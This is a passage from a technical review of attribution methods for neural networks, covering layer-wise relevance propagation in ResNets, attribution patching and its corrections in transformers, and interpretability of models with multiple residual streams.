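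An example image shows the artefacts, but there is no measurement of how much the rescaling reduces them. The rescaling can't remove their source, because three quarters of the positions still receive relevance from the branch alone. Both this explanation and the evidence on gradients point to strided layers as the cause, not identity shortcuts.

To compare methods, Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the highest-ranked pixels of 2,000 synthetic ImageNet-style pictures, blackened the rest and measured accuracy. On ResNet-50, relative LRP did better than two versions of the rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately. They left out the ε- and γ-rules because both gave poor maps. No version divided relevance differently at the additions, so the comparison gives little evidence on whether the treatment of skip connections helped.

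### Merging batch normalisation into convolutions

Most ResNets have another operation that LRP can handle in several ways. After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$, divides by the square root of a fixed variance $v$ plus a small constant $\epsilon$, multiplies by a learned scale $a$ and adds a learned shift $c$. If a convolution with weights $w$ and bias $b$ comes just before it, the two together are a single convolution:

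$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{a}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{a}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,(b-\mu)+c .$$

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed this merger to prepare networks for LRP. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) treats it as one way of rewriting a network into an equivalent form that suits the explanation method. The network's outputs and true gradients stay the same, but the relevance can change.

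For example, suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a convolution, which outputs 2, and normalisation then multiplies this by −1 and adds 3, giving 1. If relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged and the convolution follows the $z^+$-rule, the first input receives all of it. If the two layers are merged, the contributions become −3 and 1, plus a constant of 3, so the first input receives nothing. The merged version correctly reflects the direction of the first input's effect, since a larger first contribution would lower the output. Otsuki and colleagues passed relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, so their maps can contain this error wherever a learned scale is negative.

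In the original ResNet design, every normalisation follows a convolution and is easy to merge with it. In the 2016 design, the first normalisation of each branch acts on the output of an addition, so no single convolution precedes it, and a ReLU separates it from the next convolution. For a normalisation followed by a ReLU, *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* first replaces the ReLU with a version that has an adjustable threshold. The normalisation can then move past the ReLU and merge with the next convolution.

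Merging leaves the values $s$ and $m$ at each addition as they were. It therefore settles nothing about how to divide relevance there.

### Whether conservation is evidence of faithfulness

All three divisions of 3 and −2 satisfy conservation, so conservation can't be used to choose among them. A rule that assigned the whole score to one corner pixel would also satisfy it.

Suppose that a rule copied the full relevance into both routes at every addition instead of dividing it equally. Every path back to the input crosses all 16 additions in ResNet-50, so each pixel would receive exactly $2^{16}$ times what it receives under equal division, provided that the rules inside the branches are the same. After the usual rescaling for display, the two maps would be identical, even though equal division satisfies conservation and copying badly violates it.

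*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the output is 5. LRP sends 4 of it through one hidden unit because it follows only the last layer's proportions. The paper's own rule balances all the layers at once and sends 10/3 through that unit. The paper also reports tests on 200 photographs, which measure conservation error separately from faithfulness. The $z^+$-rule's largest relative conservation error was only 2 in 10 million, even though its maps lose information about the later layers. The quantised maps of Otsuki and colleagues scored better than the unrounded ones, although rounding changes the total relevance.

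Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, defend LRP with three arguments. The rules create or destroy little relevance, which they argue keeps the map strongly tied to the output. The backward pass uses every weight and activation, and the rules follow from approximate Taylor expansions at each neuron (deep Taylor decomposition). Sixt and colleagues thought their own results were a reason to re-examine that derivation. The rank-one theorem also shows that a backward pass can use every weight without every weight affecting the map. Binder and colleagues replied differently, arguing that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the later layers change.

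Bassi and colleagues also trained classifiers, including ResNets, with a penalty on any relevance that LRP assigned to the image background. The trained networks resisted misleading backgrounds that the researchers had added on purpose, and they outperformed several other models on chest X-rays from hospitals absent from the training data. The penalty should not have made the networks ignore the background if LRP had nothing to do with what they used. The results therefore support LRP as a measure of background influence across many images, though they do not show that the relevance within a single map is divided correctly.

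Their method also depends on negative relevance. Because the $z^+$-rule ignores evidence against a class, they considered a penalty based on that rule alone insufficient and combined it with a map from the ε-rule. They agree with Sixt and colleagues on this point.

Other users of LRP choose its rules by experiment. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked genes in order of relevance and selected the combination of rules that did best for each network. LRP then scored highest on every network in the study, but it had an advantage because its rules were chosen with the same test that ranked the methods. None of these networks is a ResNet, and nobody seems to have used such a test on a ResNet to compare proportional, absolute and equal division with everything else held fixed.

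## 2024 onwards: gradient-based attribution in transformers

Researchers who study language models often want to know which internal components produced an answer, as well as which words in the prompt mattered. A component can be an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or a single neuron in a feed-forward block. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the gradient reaches it through every later addition. Researchers can check the gradient directly by replacing a component's output and measuring the effect.

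### Direct and indirect effects

A transformer keeps a residual stream for each token (a word or part of a word). After the last block, it normalises the stream at the final token and multiplies it by a matrix to get a logit for every possible next token. A component can have a direct effect on those logits, because the skip connections carry its output unchanged to the end, and an indirect effect, because later blocks read that output and change what they add to the stream. In the expansion of the gradient into paths, the direct effect corresponds to the path that skips every later branch, and the indirect effect to all the other paths.

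A component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises a score by 1 directly, and later blocks lower it by 0.9 in response, for a total effect of 0.1. Even if an estimate gets the direct effect right, a 10% error in the indirect effect then causes a 90% error in the total. Overstating the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and understating it by 10% gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

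The gradient is correct in this example. For a very small change in the component's output, the score changes at a rate of 0.1. The error comes from using that rate to predict the effect of a large change when the later blocks are nonlinear.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

Activation patching measures a component's total effect by experiment. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, for instance asking which country Barcelona is in and then which country Beijing is in. The researcher then repeats the first run with the component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and records how the score for "Spain" changes.

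Every component needs its own run, and there can be very many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate. If $a$ is the component's activation on the first prompt, $a'$ its activation on the second and $S$ the score, the estimated effect is

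$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

This is gradient × input with a difference in place of the input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once.

Kramár and colleagues used these estimates to choose which components to actually patch. A false positive wastes one run, but a component with a wrongly small estimate may never be patched. They therefore focused on false negatives and found two main causes, saturated attention and cancellation.

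### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from each token it can read. Softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid function of how well the key matches the query.

A sigmoid is almost flat at both ends. Suppose its input is 6, so the weight is 0.998, and patching the key lowers the input to −2, so the weight drops to 0.119. The true change is −0.88. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.02, which is far too small.

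The remedy for queries and keys is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use a gradient only for what comes after them. With $w$ for the original weights and $w_{\text{patch}}$ for the new ones, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\Delta = (w_{\text{patch}}-w)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial w}.$$

In the example, the change in the weight is now exactly −0.88, although later layers can still cause errors. Recomputing the weights for every key would take a lot of computation. But changing one key leaves the proportions among the other weights the same, and using this fact keeps the added computation for all queries and keys below two extra forward passes. On the city prompts, in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

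The same failure occurred with the flat ReLU in the toy network, where the derivative was 0 even though a larger change would have affected the output. It arises inside the residual branch, so removing the skip connection around the attention block would not fix it.

### Blocking the gradient one layer at a time

For cancellation, Kramár and colleagues proposed GradDrop. It sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, recomputes the estimate for every component, and repeats this for each of the $L$ layers. Since the skip connection around the blocked layer stays open, this removes exactly the paths that pass through that layer's branch. GradDrop then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

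$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat\Delta_\ell\big| ,$$

where $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The sum has $L$ terms but the divisor is $L-1$, because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0. For a set of prompts, the method averages the result over all of them.

In the earlier example, the unlucky estimate was 0.01. If the network has 12 layers and a single later layer produces the whole response of −0.99, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The final estimate is therefore (1 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10, ten times the original. It would be the same if ten later layers shared the response equally, as long as each path crossed only one of them.

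GradDrop's result of 0.10 matches the true effect only by coincidence. With the other estimate, 0.19, it would give 0.26. The method is meant to keep important components from being ranked very low, and activation patching then gives the accurate value. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect to check that cancellation was the cause. The ratio is 10 in the example above. For the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop helped most, it was 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The first two values fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

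The complete method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the attention correction. In tests on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, even plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components. GradDrop helped most on single prompt pairs. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts already removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving GradDrop out in that case.

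The choice of which effect to measure also matters. If later blocks undo nine tenths of what a component contributes, the component has a large direct effect but is not very important to the final answer. The direct effect takes little compute to calculate, but it is zero for every component at an earlier token, since those components can affect the final token only through later attention. Kramár and colleagues used the total effect as their standard and evaluated how well the methods ranked components, not how accurately they estimated effect sizes.

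### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the size of the errors. Let $\delta = a'-a$ be the change in the activation, $\Delta$ the true effect and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

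Software can compute the first term by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction $\delta$, without building the whole matrix. Adding the term to $\hat\Delta$ gives a second-order estimate for about one extra backward pass. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score far below 1 means the correction is small compared with the estimate. Cancellation makes the score large because it shrinks the estimate, which is the denominator. If the estimate is 0.01 when the true effect is 0.10, and second-order terms explain the whole difference, the score is 9.

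For large changes, a single correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal parts and adds up a second-order estimate for each. In the sigmoid example, the true value is −0.88. The first-order estimate is −0.02, a single correction gives −0.10, and five steps give −0.92. In theory, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

Zhang and Wang found that the nonlinearity at the patched component poorly predicted the error. The second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on the neuron alone gave errors above 750%. They attribute the difference to how later layers respond to the patch. They describe AtP\* as a local fix. This is true of its attention correction but not of GradDrop, which changes the gradient through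 later layers.

The table gives the mean error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the numbers task, it has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. In the facts task, it has to complete ordinary factual statements. Integrated gradients here follow the line from the old activation to the new one.

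| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, numbers | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
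| Gemma-2-2B, numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

A single correction reduced the error in every row except the first, Pythia-410M on the names task. There it more than doubled the error, because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. Using five steps removed most of that increase.

The remaining errors on the facts task are harder to explain. By completeness, integrated gradients along this line must give the true effect exactly with enough steps, but after ten steps the error for Pythia-410M is still 63.9%. On the names task, the error was slightly higher with 35 steps (about 18.5%) than with ten. If curvature were the whole problem, more steps should have reduced the error, so part of the reported error may have another source, such as a difference between how the study calculated its estimates and its reference values.

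The reliability score is useful, but it flags many sound estimates for correction. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. In GPT-2, correcting only the components with a score above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

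### Relevance patching

Another fix changes the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method, called relevance patching, takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

Its most important rule applies to a transformer's normalisation layers, which divide the stream by a measure of its size. The rule treats that divisor as a constant. To see why this helps, suppose a layer divides a vector of two numbers by its length, and the score is the first number of the result. For the vector (3, 0), the score is 1. Patching in (0, 3) lowers it to 0, so the true effect is −1.

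The gradient at (3, 0) is zero in both directions. Making the first number larger also makes the length larger, and the ratio stays at 1. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of 0. If the divisor stays fixed at 3, the gradient is (1/3, 0) and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. This estimate is exact because the two vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues report that Neel Nanda had earlier observed that patched and original activations usually have similar lengths even when they point in different directions. Nanda had also recommended keeping the divisor fixed.

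Two further rules cover activation functions and gates. Many transformers use GELU or SiLU, which multiply their input by a smooth function of that input, and the method treats the second factor as a constant. When a feed-forward block multiplies two branches together, the method gives each branch half of the usual gradient.

The addition in a residual block needs no separate rule because the skip connection and the residual branch receive the same coefficient. This divides the attribution between them in proportion to their values, as gradient × input does.

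Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task. Each cell in the table gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
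| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better in every comparison except the one on GPT-2 small's attention outputs. Its largest gains were for the residual stream and for feed-forward outputs, where patches tend to be large. In GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward block acts almost like a second embedding, so replacing its output changes much of the model's information about a word. Agreement was much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

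These models all kept their skip connections, and both methods used the same gradient through the additions. Changing only the treatment of normalisation, activation functions and gates raised one correlation from 0.01 to 0.96. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated effects are the right size, though, and a few very large effects can dominate it. All the correlations also come from a single task. Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their comparison because it worked at a different level of detail, so it is unclear which repair is more accurate.

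### Attribution to image patches

The same layers cause trouble when the aim is to explain a prediction in terms of its inputs. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, study this in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They start from a version of completeness that includes biases. A function $f$ with input $x$ and biases $b_i$ is complete in this sense if

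$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\,b_i .$$

In other words, gradient × input for the input and all the biases must add up to the output.

Their first three theorems explain why ordinary ResNets have this property. Any function that behaves locally like a matrix multiplication plus a constant is complete, which covers convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation after training. A chain of complete functions is complete, and so is the sum of two complete functions. The last result applies to skip connections, so their additions preserve the total.

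Gradient × input attributions for a product or quotient of two variables generally don't add up to the output. If two factors are 3 and 4, their product is 12. The derivative with respect to the first factor is 4, so gradient × input gives that factor 4 × 3 = 12. The second factor also gets 12, so the total is 24, twice the output. For the quotient 12/4 = 3, the numerator gets 3 and the denominator gets −3, so the total is 0.

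Normalisation layers have the second problem. Doubling the input to such a layer leaves the output almost unchanged, with a tiny difference due to the constant that prevents division by zero. Gradient × input attributions add up to the rate at which the output changes when the whole input grows in proportion, which is almost zero here. The positive and negative attributions to the layer's input therefore nearly cancel, however large the output is.

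This affects a residual block unevenly. Suppose that the skip connection contributes 2 to a score of 5, and a branch that starts with normalisation contributes 3. If the branch has no biases and nothing else in it breaks completeness, gradient × input gives the input a total of 2, because the skip connection still contributes 2 but the branch adds nothing to the total. Someone who looked only at the attributions might conclude that the skip connection was given too much credit, although the normalisation is the cause.

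Two more theorems lead to the repair. If both factors in a product are complete, multiplying their gradients by weights that add up to 1 restores the right total. Alternatively, one can treat one factor as a constant, and then only the other needs to be complete. LibraGrad applies these ideas to four kinds of layer:

- In attention, it treats the weights as constants and passes gradient only to the values.
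- In GELU and SiLU, it treats the nonlinear factor as a constant.
- Where two branches are multiplied, it gives each half of its gradient.
- In normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant.

All the rules except the one for attention match those that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used. The model's predictions do not change, but the maps are no longer computed from the true derivative.

The table gives average scores on a deletion test and an outline test for up to seven vision transformers. The outline test compares the attribution map with the object's position. Higher scores are better on both tests. FullGrad+ adds up gradient × input at every layer and the bias contributions. TokenTM, which was designed for transformers, combines gradients with attention weights. Its averages leave out one model on which it cannot run.

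| Method | Deletion, ordinary gradient | Deletion, repaired | Outline, ordinary gradient | Outline, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| TokenTM | 49.8 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

A random ranking scored 25.4 and 38.3 on the two tests, and integrated gradients scored 32.1 and 43.3. TokenTM was well ahead of FullGrad+ with ordinary gradients, but FullGrad+ led on both tests with the repaired gradients. Much of the apparent need for transformer-specific methods therefore came from flaws in the ordinary gradients.

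The repair did not improve every result in Mehri and colleagues' tables, although they describe the improvement as universal. It lowered the outline score of Grad-CAM+ from 60.3 to 46.7 on one model and the deletion score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6 on a set of X-rays.

They also removed the repairs from FullGrad+ one at a time on a model called EVA2-S. On the deletion test, the full method scored 71.7 and ordinary gradients scored 48.0. Removing the normalisation repair lowered the score to 49.9, eliminating almost all of the gain over ordinary gradients. The score was 65.2 without the attention repair, 67.0 without the repair for multiplied branches, and 71.6 without the repair for activation functions. The repairs also interact, since removing both the normalisation and attention repairs gave 61.2, a higher score than removing the normalisation repair alone.

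Like conservation, completeness does not determine how to divide credit between the factors of a product, since any pair of weights that add up to 1 would satisfy it. LibraGrad's attention rule has a clearer weakness. It holds the attention weights constant, so a patch that determines only whether the model attends to a second patch or a third gets no credit, even though changing it could reverse the prediction. The correction in AtP\* instead calculates the change in the attention weights exactly. That makes sense for measuring the effect of a query or key, whereas LibraGrad divides up an output that the attention weights have already helped to produce.

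### What the addition contributes to the error

If every block after a component were linear, attribution patching would be exact, however strongly the direct and indirect effects opposed each other. In the opening example, it would always give 0.1. The residual addition is itself linear, so it adds nothing to the second-order term that Zhang and Wang calculate, and it preserves completeness.

The addition can still make an existing error more serious. Suppose the later blocks' response contributes −0.9 to a component's effect, and the estimate of that response is off by 10%, or 0.09. Once the skip connection adds a direct effect of +1, the total effect is only 0.1, so the same error is 90% of the total. Networks without skip connections can have the same problem when two units push the score in opposite directions, but a residual stream gives every component a direct effect that later blocks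 can offset.

The errors begin in the nonlinear layers. Flat regions of the softmax hide the effects of queries and keys. Normalisation divides by the stream's size, which hides the effect of replacing one activation with another of similar length and makes attributions to a branch add up to zero. Multiplying branches causes the same output to be counted twice. Of these, normalisation harmed the attributions most in the test on EVA2-S, but Zhang and Wang list it among the nearly linear parts of a transformer. Both descriptions can be right because one attention head usually changes the size of the whole stream very little, so the divisor hardly changes, while replacing the whole stream or attributing a score to all of it is a much larger operation.

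The comparison with ResNets supports the view that normalisation, rather than skip connections, makes the attributions vanish. Both kinds of network have skip connections, but the batch normalisation in a trained ResNet divides by a fixed number, so it does not cause the problem. The problem appears in transformers, where the divisor depends on the input.

### Models with several residual streams

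These conclusions assume that a skip connection copies its input. In models with hyper-connections, which mix several residual streams at every layer, a component's direct effect depends on all the later mixing matrices.

Suppose a model has two streams, and each layer keeps 90% of each stream in place and moves 10% to the other. If a component writes only to the first stream, then after ten layers about 55% of its output is in the first stream and 45% is in the second. A researcher who followed only the first stream would miss nearly half of the component's direct effect.

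Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four streams and tested what each one contributes. They set two streams to zero at a given layer and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the damage this repaired. The mixing weights stayed at their original values throughout. The table gives the percentage repaired, averaged over layers.

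| Stream left at zero | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 84.4 | – | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 58.5 | – | 71.5 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 66.6 | 72.8 | – |

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 repaired most of the damage from losing both, which Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Streams 1 and 3 were less equal, with stream 3 repairing 82.4% of the damage from losing both and stream 1 repairing 66.6%, although their activations were similar. Similar activations are therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses each stream.

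These percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams added equal amounts to the logits, removing both would cause four times the divergence of removing one, so restoring either would eliminate 75% of it. The figures for streams 0 and 2 are 74.8% and 80.6%. Two streams that each carry half of the signal could therefore produce nearly the same result as two that carry copies of it, though setting whole streams to zero is probably too large a change for this calculation to be accurate.

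The experiment also gives no sign that one stream dominates, although Alimaskina and colleagues did find a dominant stream in other models with hyper-connections. If one stream had carried most of the signal, restoring any other stream without it would have repaired little.

Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. They don't list the methods, but the formulas show where the assumption enters.

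| Method | Dependence on a single stream |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | None in principle, but the researcher must choose which streams to patch |
| Attribution patching, with or without the second-order correction | None in the formula, which differentiates whatever function the model computes |
| Direct effect on the logits | Assumes that the skip connections carry a component's output to the end unchanged |
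| GradDrop | Assumes that a layer affects later ones only through the output it adds |
| Relevance patching and LibraGrad | Have no rules for the weights that read from, write to and mix the streams |

The missing rules matter because the mixing weights usually depend on the streams themselves. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model calculates these weights from a normalised copy of all the streams. The skip connection then multiplies the streams by weights that also depend on the input, so it is no longer linear and can add curvature. The total attribution is preserved, apart from biases, because scaling all the streams together leaves the normalised copy unchanged. But the gradient for each stream now includes that stream's influence on the mixing. Holding the mixing weights constant,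 as Peng and colleagues did in their experiment, would naturally extend relevance patching and LibraGrad, though nobody seems to have tested that extension.

The streams' gradients can also depend on which score is being explained. Agarwal and colleagues added two or four streams to a text encoder used for search and trained it on two objectives, matching exact words and matching meanings. In one version, each objective used the output of a different half of the streams. The gradients of both objectives were spread across all the streams through most of the network, but in the last layers each objective's gradient became concentrated on the streams assigned to it. This did not happen when both objectives used all the streams. Examining only one stream near the output of the specialised model could therefore show a strong gradient for one objective and almost none for the other, even though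 both relied on the same earlier layers.
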